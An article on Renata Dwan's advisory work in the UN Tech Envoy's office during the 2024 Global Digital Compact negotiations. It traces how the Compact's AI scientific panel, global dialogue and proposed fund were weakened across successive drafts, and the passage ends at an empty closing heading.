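# Renata Dwan's work on the UN Global Digital Compact and its provisions on AI

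## Dwan's post and how the Compact was made

Renata Dwan is an Irish specialist in international security. In 2024 she was special adviser in the office of the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (the Tech Envoy's office, or OSET) while governments negotiated the Global Digital Compact. The Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and artificial intelligence. World leaders adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. According to the UN's official page on the process, *Global Digital Compact*, the agreement is the first comprehensive global framework for digital cooperation and AI governance.

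Dwan worked for the office that supported the Compact's negotiation, but she did not negotiate it herself. Her public record on the Compact consists mainly of a statement to an internet policy meeting in February 2024, a panel in Geneva that May and a CNN interview in December.

### From peacekeeping to digital policy

Dwan's earlier career was in peace and security. She was born in 1969 and has a doctorate in international relations from Oxford. From 1997 to 1999 she worked on European security at the EastWest Institute in Budapest. She then ran the armed conflict programme of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute until 2005, according to the United Nations announcement of a later appointment. She joined the UN that year. Her posts there included chief of staff of the supervision mission in Syria and chief of policy and best practices for the departments that run peacekeeping.

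In March 2018 she became director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. She doubled the size of its research teams and built programmes linking arms control to emerging technologies and other subjects, according to *Renata Dwan Joins as Deputy Director and Senior Executive Officer*, published by Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. She became deputy director of Chatham House on 16 November 2020, to oversee its 12 research teams.

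Technology becomes more prominent in her biographies over time. The UNIDIR announcement doesn't mention it, and the Chatham House release has only the one phrase about emerging technologies. The Doha Forum's *Dr. Renata Dwan*, a speaker biography from after the Compact's adoption, lists digital governance at UNIDIR, the responsible use of technology in peacekeeping, and digital initiatives at Chatham House. Some of this is the usual tailoring of a CV to a new job. Her longest experience was in UN-wide policy reviews, on peacekeeping and on the reform of police and armies, which probably prepared her better for guiding a text through the UN than it sounds.

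None of these biographies gives the dates she worked in the Tech Envoy's office. The earliest dated evidence of her there is her statement of 27 February 2024, and the latest is CNN's *UN adviser on navigating the risks of AI*, published on 11 December 2024. So it is unclear whether she worked on the 2023 consultations, although she later spoke of them as something "we" had done.

Her present position is just as uncertain. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's undated *Renata Dwan* lists her as a non-resident fellow there and a senior consulting fellow at Chatham House. It omits the Tech Envoy post, so the page may predate that job. TRENDS Research's *Renata Dwan*, also undated, still lists her as Chatham House's deputy director. The Tech Envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on 1 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *About the Office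 for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, and none of the biographies lists her there.

### What a special adviser could do

The mandate of Dwan's office is a better guide to her role than her title of special adviser. The UN created the office in 2021, and Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, became envoy in 2022. OSET's *Implementation of Outcomes of the World Summit on the Information Society* (2023) describes the office's contribution to the Compact as "knowledge support". The office helped the co-facilitators, the two ambassadors appointed to run the negotiations, to organise consultations. It also ran an online call for contributions and tried to draw in participants from Africa, India and Mexico. In OSET's *Second IGF 2024 Open Consultations* (2024), an official whom the transcript does not name said, "We serve as the Secretariat for that process."

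A secretariat arranges meetings, circulates papers, briefs outsiders and advises the drafters, but it has no vote. The co-facilitators wrote the drafts, and member states decided what stayed in. An adviser can still have considerable influence, because whoever summarizes several hundred submissions for two busy ambassadors affects which points get into the text. Public documents show almost none of this influence.

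The Doha Forum biography credits Dwan with leading "support to the elaboration" of the Compact, which suggests she ran the staff work, a smaller claim than authorship. Nothing on record contradicts this, but organisers commonly get such biographies from the speakers. re:publica's *Who cares about international digital policy?* (2024), the programme entry for a conference panel that included Dwan, names Gill as a driving force of the process.

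Outsiders did not always distinguish the office's role from that of the co-facilitators. The Columbia Institute for Tele-Information's *The UN's Global Digital Compact* (2024) records that the Columbia University professor Eli Noam, opening a seminar on the first draft in April 2024, described the text as drafted by the Tech Envoy "or released by them". Dwan's own use of "we" added to the ambiguity. On the Geneva panel she said "We put a huge priority on digital public infrastructure", meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments, and shortly afterwards spoke of what the co-facilitators were "offering". Her "we" could mean the office, the UN or everyone involved, so it should not be taken as a claim of authorship.

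Henri Eli Monceau, an ambassador for the Francophonie (the organisation of French-speaking states), moderated that panel and introduced her as someone who was not negotiating. According to the machine-generated transcript in Digital Watch's *Stocktaking exercise of the Global Digital Compact process* (2024), he then asked what she would find missing in the draft if she were a state. She said it lacked both detail on how states would carry out their commitments and the money to do so. In her post, she was evidently free to criticise the draft in public while states were still negotiating it.

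### The Compact and the institutions before it

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the Compact in *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 report on the future of international cooperation. A high-level panel on digital cooperation had reported in 2019, and Guterres had followed it with a "roadmap" in 2020. Member states also pledged to improve digital cooperation that year, when they marked the UN's 75th anniversary. States had asked for more cooperation in general terms, but the idea of a compact came from the Secretary-General, and this influenced much of the later argument about who was setting the agenda.

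William Drake, who organised the Columbia seminar, summarised the two camps there. Supporters thought that the newer digital issues had no proper place in the UN and that agreements among small groups of countries left too many others without a say. Sceptics expected the UN to build more bureaucracy and host geopolitical contests, at a time when it was switching off lights and lifts in its Geneva buildings to save money.

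The first full text, the zero draft of 1 April 2024, had five objectives, which the adopted Compact kept with changes of wording:

1. close the digital divides and speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's development targets for 2030;
2. let more people and countries share in the digital economy;
3. keep the online world safe, secure and open to everyone;
4. make the governance of data between countries fairer;
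5. govern emerging technologies, including AI, for humanity.

Under the last of these the draft proposed a scientific panel on AI, a yearly global dialogue and a fund.

Because the Compact is non-binding, a state that ignores it breaks no law. Its force is political: governments have publicly accepted its commitments, and others can ask whether they have kept them. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023), a critique from the outside advisers to a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, called the process both non-binding and "concerningly influential". On the Geneva panel, Dwan defended the non-binding form, arguing that digital agreements needed more agility than conventions that take five years to negotiate and then last forever. She said regular reviews against specific targets could provide some of the discipline that a non-binding agreement lacks.

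The UN had been working on these questions for two decades. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, according to a timeline by the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU, 2024). The summit produced a declaration of principles, a plan of action and a follow-up process based largely in Geneva. UN agencies still report under its "action lines", such as infrastructure, access to information and security. WSIS also led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly open meeting first held in 2006. Governments discuss internet policy there alongside companies, engineers, academics and civil society, whom UN documents call stakeholders, but the forum does not negotiate agreements. The General Assembly was to discuss renewing the IGF's mandate in 2025, as part of the twenty-year review of WSIS (IISD, *Internet Governance Forum Pivots to Global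 Digital Compact*, 2023).

So people who had spent years in these forums watched the Compact, with its base in New York, rather warily.

### From the first consultations to adoption

The President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden as co-facilitators in October 2022. A year later Zambia took Rwanda's place. Consultations opened with member states on 30 January 2023 and with stakeholders on 3 and 10 February. Eight thematic sessions, or "deep dives", followed between 27 March and 14 June, on:

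- digital inclusion and connectivity
- internet governance
- data protection
- human rights online
- AI and other emerging technologies
- digital trust and security
- the global digital commons
- the SDGs

Meanwhile the Tech Envoy's office ran an open call for written contributions until 30 April 2023 and put every one of them online.

In May 2023, with the deep dives still under way, the Secretary-General published a policy brief with his own proposals for the Compact. The Tech Envoy's office had led its preparation, with contributions from over 45 UN entities. This was awkward because the office was also helping the co-facilitators hear what everyone else wanted. The advisers to the Freedom Online Coalition complained that the brief set the agenda before anyone had analysed the input. The dates support this complaint, particularly on AI. The advisers' reading list includes a critique of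 the Secretary-General's vision dated 24 May, so the brief was apparently public before the deep dive on AI took place on 25 May.

The brief's most disputed idea was a yearly Digital Cooperation Forum, which critics thought would duplicate the IGF under tighter government control. According to Drake, stakeholders strongly opposed the forum and it was eventually dropped, which is some evidence that objections from outside government could change the plan.

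In September 2023 the co-facilitators circulated a letter summarising what they had heard. In it they stressed the need for a common understanding of AI's risks, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. Two rounds of informal consultation followed in 2024, the first on 12 and 13 February and the second on 29 February and 1 March. Each round had one day for states and one for stakeholders.

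Dwan spoke to the IGF's planning meeting between those rounds, on 27 February. In *First IGF 2024 Open Consultations*, Dwan (2024) traced the Compact to *Our Common Agenda* and to the digital divide, with 2.6 billion people still unconnected. She added that the arrival of ChatGPT, and the discussion of AI governance that came with it, had "turbocharged" cooperation. Her account fits the order of events, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a year after Guterres had proposed the Compact. CNN was wrong to introduce AI as "the latest addition" to the framework, because *Our Common Agenda* had already listed the regulation of AI among the subjects the Compact might cover, and it later became a higher priority.

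Most of the statement was practical. The co-facilitators had circulated a two-page outline and wanted to know whether its structure was right before they began drafting. Written comments were due by 8 March. The zero draft would follow by the end of the month, and governments would then negotiate. Dwan also reassured her audience, which had recently seen a rival to the IGF proposed. She said the IGF's role had come up many times in the consultations and they could expect the draft to mention it. Five weeks later, the draft reaffirmed the IGF as a key platform for internet governance.

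The outline had four thematic areas, and the digital economy was not one of them. On 7 March the Tech Envoy's office held an informal discussion on the digital economy, where the head of the UN's trade and development body spoke (Grynspan, 2024, *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology's informal discussion*). By 1 April inclusion in the digital economy was the second of the draft's five objectives, and in Geneva Dwan singled it out as a critical theme. This sequence shows that the office had an opportunity to influence the draft, but it does not prove that the office added the objective, since states and others were sending in comments in the same weeks.

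States met for a first reading of the draft on 5 April, held further readings on 2 and 16 May, and negotiated revised drafts over the summer. Stakeholders did not take part in the negotiations but had four online briefings, on 24 April, 21 May, 21 June and 22 August. States adopted the Compact a month after the last briefing.

### How open the process was

The UN's case for its own openness rests largely on counts of participants and submissions. UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a set of slides shown to a UN commission in Geneva on 17 April 2024 that names no presenter, counts 15 meetings and deep dives with over 5,000 participants. It also counts over 400 contributions to the open call from more than 6,000 entities, many of which must have signed joint submissions. The consultation on the outline brought in over 160 more contributions. In November 2023, OSET had reported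 ten consultations with over 3,000 participants, so interest held up as the drafting approached. Neither document explains whether someone who attended five sessions was counted once or five times, and the figures don't show whether anyone's views changed the text.

Civil society groups wrote to the co-facilitators on 24 May 2023 to object that nobody knew how speakers from the floor were chosen, and that governments, UN agencies and companies had received preference over human rights organisations. They also objected that the deep dives had been cut from six hours to three, beginning with the one on human rights. The official timetable is consistent with this. It gives three hours each to human rights and AI, and AI shared its day with digital trust and security.

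Chris Buckridge, a consultant from the internet's technical community and an adviser to the IGF, said at the Columbia Institute for Tele-Information's seminar that there had been no strong records of what input the consultations had received or how it would affect the result. But after reading the zero draft, he thought the co-facilitators had clearly been listening. Anriette Esterhuysen of the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, agreed that they had done a "fairly decent job", pointing out that the draft differed substantially from the earlier policy briefs. Neither had an obvious motive to flatter the UN, and both had plenty of other criticisms of the text.

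On the Geneva panel on 30 May 2024, Jérôme Bellion-Jourdan, a former EU diplomat who now works on negotiation methods, asked how a text about digital technology could still be negotiated in such a traditional way, and how more citizens might take part. Dwan pointed to experiments that she did not claim were perfect: the regional dialogues, the broadcast meetings and, above all, the open call, which had let everyone read what the European Union, China or Nokia had asked for.

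The open call meets half of Buckridge's complaint, because its complete public archive is a strong record of written input, better than many negotiations offer. It doesn't meet the other half, because the archive cannot show why one request ended up in the draft and another did not. The call also closed eleven months before there was a draft to comment on. The comparable figure for the negotiating phase is the total length of those four online briefings, six and a half hours.

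Governments also differed in their capacity to negotiate. Speaking after Dwan, who had no chance to reply, Monceau recalled that many delegations he met in New York at the start of the process had no experts on the subject and very few staff for everything that the Summit of the Future covered. A Belgian delegate in the audience said that colleagues in New York kept sending questions to Geneva, where the expertise was, in order to be able to negotiate at all. Both diplomats' accounts support a 2023 warning from the advisers to the Freedom Online Coalition that New York delegations tend to be generalists. Publishing all four hundred submissions helps a ministry with a digital department but does little for a small delegation without one, for which so many documents are a burden.

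Dwan partly agreed. She had worked in both cities and said she found Geneva more accessible to civil society and better suited to dialogue with stakeholders. But she argued for New York because the General Assembly forces everyone to come together, while Geneva's specialised bodies can end up working in isolation, and because the UN runs its development agenda from New York. These are reasonable grounds for reaching the final agreement there, but weaker grounds for holding so much of the consultation there too, although remote participation made the location matter less.

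Dwan hardly defended the UN's method of negotiation. She told Bellion-Jourdan that she fully agreed with him about using 19th-century tools on 21st-century problems, and that formal haggling over phrases "really often obscures what it is we're trying to do". She gave the example of connectivity, where states could bargain over a paragraph for months without having to ask why a third of the world was still offline.

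## Dwan's case for governing AI through the UN

Dwan was critical of how the UN negotiates, but she argued firmly that AI belonged on its agenda. She made this argument most fully to CNN in December 2024 at the Doha Forum, a yearly meeting of policy leaders in Qatar. On the Geneva panel that May, when the Compact was still a draft, she had explained what the UN would set up. CNN introduced the Compact as "a proposed framework", but world leaders had adopted it eleven weeks before the interview appeared, so she was now defending an agreed text.

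There is little other record of her case. A Qatari newspaper covered a roundtable she joined in Doha that same week. She also spoke on 27 May 2024 at the WSIS Forum, the Geneva event that hosted the panel three days later. According to the automatic summary in Digital Watch's *Leaders TalkX* (2024), she discussed human rights, digital trust and safety, and development, apparently without mentioning AI. She seems to have published no article or paper on AI governance between 2023 and 2026. The record of her case therefore consists of a few short spoken answers. CNN edited one set for length and a machine transcribed the other, so some gaps in the argument may come from the editing or transcription.

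### From a global technology to global governance

Dwan uses the word "governance" broadly enough to cover both a law against a dangerous product and a yearly conference. She told CNN that it meant how people think about managing, regulating and using AI to get its benefits while avoiding risks that nobody fully understands yet.

Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI is global in its make-up. It depends on raw materials from all over the world, on data that crosses borders, and on developers who work internationally.
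2. Many governments still want AI of their own, including models, training and AI centres, partly because of geopolitical tension.
3. Not every state can build it. Data centres alone need huge amounts of energy.
4. Most countries will therefore need to cooperate to get much good out of AI.
5. Its governance must be global as well. The technology changes so fast that states have to keep learning from one another, even when politics makes talking difficult.

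In the interview, Dwan goes straight from the first step to the conclusion: "So it is a global technology, and its governance must be global." The conclusion doesn't follow from that step alone. A cotton shirt may pass through four countries before anyone wears it, and nobody thinks shirts need global governance. The argument also needs the premise that either one country's use of AI can harm people in another, or countries that act separately will manage AI badly.

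Dwan told the Doha roundtable that AI was reshaping global security and that the risk of misuse made global governance necessary, according to Gulf Times' *Experts stress need for governance of AI, to safeguard global security* (2024). Doha Forum's programme (2024) shows that the session covered AI and cyber technology, weapons of mass destruction, and minerals for military use. These topics largely explain why the risk would call for global governance. A cyberattack can cross the border of the country whose lax rules allowed it, so no government can protect its people through domestic law alone. The newspaper only paraphrases Dwan, and spells her name "Duan", so its exact wording is weak evidence of what she said. But as a former head of the UN's disarmament institute, she is unlikely to have overlooked the cross-border risk.

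In the CNN interview, Dwan relies on the other premise, that most countries can't manage alone. Later figures support her. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for digital technology), said in GZERO Media's *AI for Good depends on global cooperation, says ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2025) that only 32 countries had meaningful computing capacity and that 85% of countries had no AI strategy.

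The same figures also help Dwan's opponents. If so few countries can build advanced AI, they could agree on rules among themselves without waiting for more than 190 governments. Dwan herself said on the Geneva panel that groups of states were doing a good deal outside the UN and that their work was "to be recommended", according to Digital Watch's transcript, though this is probably a transcription error for "commended". Her case for the UN is that everyone else needs a place in the discussion too. This is mainly an argument from fairness, although rules written without input from most of AI's users may also suit them badly.

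It is less clear why the countries that have AI should want to share it. Another session at the Doha Forum, the day before the roundtable, was about how much knowledge and material the producers of crucial technologies should give away. Dwan's points about minerals and energy suggest a possible reason to share, since leading developers need both and may have to get them abroad. She didn't take the argument that far in the interview. A shortage of energy also doesn't require going through the UN, because a deal with a neighbour or a power company might be enough.

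Her conclusion is also milder than it sounds, since in the interview she asked for a yearly policy dialogue, with meetings such as Doha feeding into it. In Geneva an Indian participant asked for a single UN body for all technology, because countries could not make themselves heard at so many events. Dwan sympathised but said it would be wrong to think AI could "sit in one house", since digital technology is now part of health, agriculture and the environment. She evidently wanted many institutions to coordinate better, with no world regulator. A yearly dialogue among all states is much easier to accept than common rules they must all obey, but it is a weak protection against misuse, which was the better reason for governing AI globally.

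Amandeep Singh Gill, the envoy Dwan advised, made much the same case. He argued in BMZ Digital.Global's *5 Questions for…Amandeep Singh Gill* that the main technology problems "transcend national boundaries". His example was the interview itself, which would travel through undersea cables and sit on networks under several legal systems. This example is more useful than Dwan's supply chains because it shows how several countries' laws can apply to the same piece of data.

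Not all governments have accepted the conclusion. In *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA*, Kara (2025) observed clear tension at that year's General Assembly between supporters and sceptics of centralised governance. In July 2026 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa told UN News (2026) that no country could deal with AI on its own and that the UN could provide the answer, then asked, "will its Member States move?"

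### Catching up or falling back

Dwan's central question is whether AI will let most of the world catch up in development or leave it further behind. She told CNN that many countries in the global south saw a chance to "leapfrog", or skip a stage of development, as some countries did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landline networks. Her example was a health service that modernises and automates its work. But the digital divide could widen for countries that lack the data to train AI models or access to new AI products.

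Those two shortages have different remedies. Cheaper products might solve the lack of access, which keeps a country from using AI at all. A country that lacks data can still use systems built elsewhere, but these may contain little information about its languages or common diseases. This second problem is large in Africa. GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated* (2026) reports that researchers and developers across the continent have fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, available for training on local-language data. Big technology companies use clusters with millions. The African figure covers only chips available for that use, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

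One of the Compact's aims is inclusion in the digital economy. On the Geneva panel, Dwan said that developing states should become "not only consumers of digital technologies, but producers of value". A health ministry that buys a good foreign system gives its patients better care, but it still pays a supplier abroad, which may also keep the data and the expertise. By Dwan's standard, that country has met only half of the Compact's aim, because it has access to the technology but isn't producing value. Access is easier to achieve than production, and an agreement that achieved only access could improve poor countries' services while making those countries more dependent.

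A more basic objection to leapfrogging is that a country can skip landlines but still needs electricity. Sorina Teleanu, the other expert on the panel, directs research at the DiploFoundation, a training and analysis organisation. She relayed a remark by the ambassador of Mauritius that people were talking about AI in places that still had no electricity. Dwan thought the draft struck a good balance between old problems, such as connectivity, and new ones, such as AI. That balance is much harder to strike in the budget of a ministry that can afford to address only one.

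Eileen Donahoe of the US State Department, who spoke alongside Dwan on 27 May, was more hopeful. She thought AI might be the best chance of speeding up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals. Dwan also hoped for this but did not predict it, and she gave CNN no evidence about which outcome was more likely. She treated the outcome as something governments could still influence.

### Between optimism and doom

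When CNN asked what she would tell sceptics, Dwan described two debates. In the "techno-optimist" one, which she came close to caricaturing, AI solves every problem and everyone becomes rich and happy and lives forever. In the "doomsday" one, AI takes control of humanity or helps people make weapons of mass destruction.

Dwan called international work on the most advanced models "really critical" because it dealt with their safety risks and with keeping humans in control throughout. So she shared many of the second camp's concerns, even though she gave it an unflattering name. But she objected that this work left out other problems. She wanted governments to also consider AI deepening the divides within societies, between communities and across borders, and threats to information integrity, meaning whether people can rely on what they read and see.

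Dwan said "also" in that answer, so she wasn't asking anyone to do less on advanced models, and she didn't rank the risks. A small foreign ministry can't follow everything, so in practice the subjects do compete for its attention. But they overlap more than the disagreement between the camps suggests. A country with no AI specialists can't check whether an imported system is safe or adapt it to its own needs. Training specialists would help with both.

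Her remedies were less detailed. She wanted societies to become "literate" about AI's threats and to build their own ability to use it well. She also wanted the UN to work far more closely with technology companies than it was used to, and to address "market limits" so that AI served the public interest. She didn't explain "market limits", but presumably she meant that companies won't build what poor countries need if it is unprofitable. The UN would then be in the awkward position of asking for help from the companies whose priorities it wanted to correct.

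The UN's tone has since become more anxious. When the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in July 2026, Guterres said that people alive now might be "the last generation able to set the terms" on which humans and machines coexist, and named "killer robots" as his chief concern. The Stack (2026) noted that many speakers talked about AI's promise, but usually after dwelling on the risks. Dwan had begun with the promise. Her insistence on keeping inequality and advanced-model safety on the same agenda still looks sound, more so than the label "doomsday" for the safety worries.

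### Her account of the three AI proposals

On the Geneva panel, Teleanu began to list what the draft Compact would create for AI, including a new "contact group" and a scientific panel that would reach a consensus on risks. Dwan broke in and set out three proposals instead.

Dwan started with the scientific panel and corrected Teleanu on its purpose. The transcript garbles her sentence, but she clearly meant that the panel was "not so much" to look at risk as to give all countries access to knowledge about trends in AI and other emerging technologies. It would also do "horizon scanning", or looking ahead for what is coming. A panel on risk would mostly tell governments how serious the dangers are, while Dwan's version would give a ministry with no AI laboratory a briefing it could trust on what the technology can do and where it is going. The same report could do both, and "not so much" doesn't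 rule out work on risk. It would be odd to exclude it, since the dangers of AI are among the trends a government most needs to know about.

Her second proposal was the yearly global dialogue. Countries were already writing their own AI strategies, and she wanted them to compare approaches, together with the other people and organisations working on AI. Her list of subjects included safety, rights, bias, discrimination, standards and interoperability (whether different countries' systems and rules can work together). She expected Geneva to lead much of the discussion of standards.

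Dwan was explaining these ideas, and nothing suggests she invented them. UN Geneva (2025) traces both the panel and the dialogue to *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. But the draft Compact already contained both that spring, before the group released its final report. According to re:publica, Gill was also closely involved in the group, so the ideas could have reached the Compact through him.

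The third proposal was a fund for AI and sustainable development. It would pay for work that countries can't do on their own, such as gathering large data sets, developing AI skills and institutions, and providing computing power. It would also support joint projects within and between countries. Of everything Dwan described, the fund bore most directly on whether poorer countries would catch up, because the scientific panel and the dialogue would not pay for computing power. She began to say what the fund was "intended to" do, then changed it to "proposed to". This was prudent because states were due to start negotiating the text article by article the following week.

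## What negotiation changed in the AI provisions

The adopted Compact kept the scientific panel and the global dialogue that Dwan had described in Geneva, but with far less detail about what either would do. It did not include the fund she had described. Instead, states asked the Secretary-General to suggest ways to pay for AI capacity-building, which means developing the skills, data and computing power a country needs to use AI.

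Nearly all of this happened in just over three months. The co-facilitators rewrote the text after each round of talks, so the drafts show what changed and when, but seldom who asked for a change.

| Version | Scope of objective 5 | Panel | Dialogue | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | AI and other emerging technologies | AI only; reports every six months | Yearly; experts from inside and outside government | $100 million target for 2025 |
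| Rev. 1, 15 May | AI and other emerging technologies | AI and emerging technologies; no set interval | Yearly "International Contact Group" of government experts | $100 million to start in 2025 |
| Rev. 2, 26 June | AI and other emerging technologies | AI only; yearly reports | Yearly; member states | Fund with no sum |
| Rev. 3, 11 July | AI only | AI only; no reports specified | Governments and stakeholders; no set interval | "Financing options" only |
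| Adopted, 22 September | AI only | As in Rev. 3 | As in Rev. 3 | "Voluntary financing options" |

The title of objective 5 also became weaker. In the United Nations zero draft, it committed states to govern emerging technologies "for humanity". From Rev. 1 onwards, it committed them to "enhance international governance" of those technologies "for the benefit of humanity", which a government could do by taking part in better international meetings, without governing AI itself. In the third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), the co-facilitators also cut "emerging technologies" from the title. No source gives their reason.

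### The scientific panel

Under the zero draft, the panel would assess the risks and opportunities of AI, report every six months, give "early warning" when necessary, and support common definitions and methods of assessment. A South Centre commentary of 24 April 2024, by four researchers at IT for Change, criticised much of the draft but called the panel timely because it could serve as a global early-warning system.

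Three weeks later, on 15 May, the co-facilitators released Rev. 1, according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024). Rev. 1 dropped the panel's early-warning role and did not mention a six-month interval. But the United Nations text expanded the panel's remit in other ways, having it study emerging technologies as well as AI and contribute to "mitigation measures", or ways of reducing the risks.

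In Rev. 2, dated 26 June, the co-facilitators undid both additions by limiting the panel to AI again and removing its work on mitigation, definitions and methods. The text required yearly reports and "balanced geographic representation" on the panel. It also replaced scientific "consensus" with scientific "understanding", a change that Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) highlighted. A panel can promote understanding with a good survey of the research, whereas seeking consensus requires its experts to state jointly what they agree on.

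Rev. 3 contained no reporting requirement. Earlier drafts had put the panel under UN auspices, but Rev. 3 placed it "within the United Nations" and assigned it "impact, risk and opportunity assessments". Both phrases remained in the adopted text. The missing reporting timetable is a small loss, because states could easily set one later. The loss of the panel's early-warning role was more serious, because that role would have let scientists warn of a problem before governments agreed there was one.

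### The dialogue

The zero draft proposed a yearly meeting of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, and experts from companies, universities, civil society and the technical community. Participants would compare ways of managing risk and promote safety standards developed through the national AI safety summits.

In Rev. 1 this became an "International Contact Group on AI Governance". Its members would be government experts responsible for AI safety and governance, and everyone else would support them from outside. The group would still meet every year, but "in the margins" of major UN conferences. Many delegates would already be attending these, which would save money and travel. That matters to small delegations, but the dialogue would have to fit around another meeting's agenda.

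Rev. 2 restored the old name but limited the yearly dialogue to member states, with stakeholders sending in their views. Rev. 3 let stakeholders take part again. The co-facilitators also removed the word "annual" and the dialogue's stated purpose of building shared understandings and best practices. The adopted text also omits a clause in Rev. 3 under which the panel's work could inform the dialogue.

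By September, the dialogue was open to almost everyone and had no set subject. The safety provisions lost the most in these cuts. Drafts after the zero draft left out the safety institutes, and in Rev. 3 the co-facilitators replaced a general aim of supporting compatible "safety standards as well as risk management" with the sharing of best practices. The adopted Compact still calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and for technical standards that uphold safety, but it doesn't require the dialogue to discuss either.

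### The fund

The zero draft asked the Secretary-General to set up a fund for AI and emerging technologies with "a target amount of 100 million US dollars at launch in 2025". Contributions would have been voluntary and could have come from governments, companies or philanthropists.

The zero draft offered support for computing capacity that could "apply existing AI models to localized data sets". The IT for Change researchers objected to this restriction. They accepted that poorer countries might need to adapt the dominant models, mostly American, in the short run, but wanted help for those countries to build their own. A month later, Dwan drew much the same distinction, between consumers of technology and producers of value. Rev. 1 met the objection, at least in its wording, because it had the fund support "compute capacity" without limiting it to the use of existing models.

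The improvement didn't last. In Rev. 2 the fund had no sum or launch date, though the Secretary-General would still establish it and report on progress within 12 months. Rev. 3 only invited him to develop "innovative financing options" for the General Assembly to consider. In *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, Surasky (2024) called this a "timid invitation".

States restored a little of the provision's strength before adoption. The final text requests the options, which is firmer than inviting them, and tells the Secretary-General to take account of his own advisory body's recommendation for a global AI fund. But it also adds the word "voluntary", and it leaves the fund as an idea for him to study, without committing states to create it.

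### Dwan's account and the draft of the day

Dwan spoke on the Geneva panel on 30 May, two weeks after Rev. 1 came out. She described the scientific panel as covering AI and other emerging technologies, which matched its wider scope in Rev. 1. Her description of the fund also matched that draft.

Dwan's description of the dialogue was out of date. She described a yearly global dialogue open to people outside government, which was closer to the zero draft, while Teleanu used the name current at the time, "contact group". Dwan's version also turned out to be closer to the final text, because the co-facilitators restored the name "dialogue" four weeks later and let stakeholders back in soon after. She may have used the older name out of habit or because she knew the new one was unpopular, but no available record shows which, and no source connects her with the change. The adopted provision has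 no counterpart to her list of subjects for the dialogue, which ranged from bias to interoperability.

Dwan's remark playing down risk was further from the text of Rev. 1, which had the panel conduct "scientific risk and evidence-based opportunity assessments", with risk first. Teleanu's summary was more accurate. Later drafts moved some way towards Dwan's view of the panel as a source of general knowledge, by removing mitigation and emphasising understanding over consensus. But risk assessment remained one of the panel's three stated tasks, so her remark is a poor guide to what states finally agreed.

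### What governments asked for

The best record of state positions on AI is from 5 April, when the co-facilitators presented the zero draft and governments first responded to it. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024) has a machine-made transcript. In it, Chola Milambo, the Zambian co-facilitator, traced the AI proposals to a General Assembly resolution on AI, the continuing work of the Secretary-General's advisory body, and contributions to the consultations. His account supports the view that the panel and the dialogue came from the advisory body. He did not mention ideas from the Tech Envoy's office.

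The clearest split was over how much the UN should do. Uganda, speaking for the G77 (the main negotiating group of developing countries) and China, wanted "a leading role for the UN" and called the AI proposals a good basis. China separately wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. The United States wanted any recommendation for UN governance of AI to be backed by rigorous analysis, and wanted to avoid duplicating existing work. Devex's *Biden administration douses U.N.'s AI governance aspirations* reports on a US paper responding to the advisory body's interim report, which argued for a central UN role.

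The drafts mostly moved towards the American position. They described the UN's role in AI governance as "central" in April, "vital" in May, "critical" in June and "important" in July, and states adopted the July word. Losing "central" probably mattered most, because that word implied that other forums would be secondary. Rev. 3 moved in the other direction by adding that the UN would help in "shaping" AI governance.

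Many governments worried about creating new bodies. Canada was "deeply concerned" about the number and size of the institutions and funds in the draft. Britain wanted more detail and discussion before the UN created a permanent panel or dialogue, and it wanted compelling evidence that new funds were needed. Switzerland, Japan and Australia wanted to use existing institutions first. The G77 shared part of this concern because the UN was short of cash. Singapore, speaking for a group of small states, wanted to keep the AI language open until the advisory body finished its report.

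Costa Rica welcomed the panel, the dialogue and the fund, but asked where governments would make the decisions that the panel and dialogue were supposed to inform. None of the later drafts specified where.

Some requests closely match later wording:

- The European Union asked for a "balanced, technology-neutral, and risk-based approach". Rev. 1 introduced a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach", and that phrase stayed.
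- Britain doubted that the UN should pursue common definitions, and the EU noted that other forums were already far ahead on defining AI. Rev. 2 removed definitions from the panel's tasks.
- The G77 and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wanted the Compact to consider effects on jobs. Rev. 1 added them to the AI section.
- The EU and the French-speaking states asked for AI that respects many languages and cultures. Rev. 2 had a new paragraph on it.

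The matches are good evidence of influence but not proof, because governments also sent written comments and several may have asked for the same thing. No source names the state behind the contact group or the panel's brief expansion to emerging technologies. The sources also don't explain why the $100 million was dropped, though Canadian and British doubts about new funds come closest to an explanation.

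Helping developing countries was much less controversial. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), a digest from the German internet registry, notes that the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building on 2 July, after an American one in March that was also aimed mainly at the global south. The Compact's text on capacity-building became more specific during the talks, with mentions of open AI models, open training data and affordable computing from Rev. 2 onwards, but the fund that might have paid for them shrank.

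### Two attempts at agreement by silence

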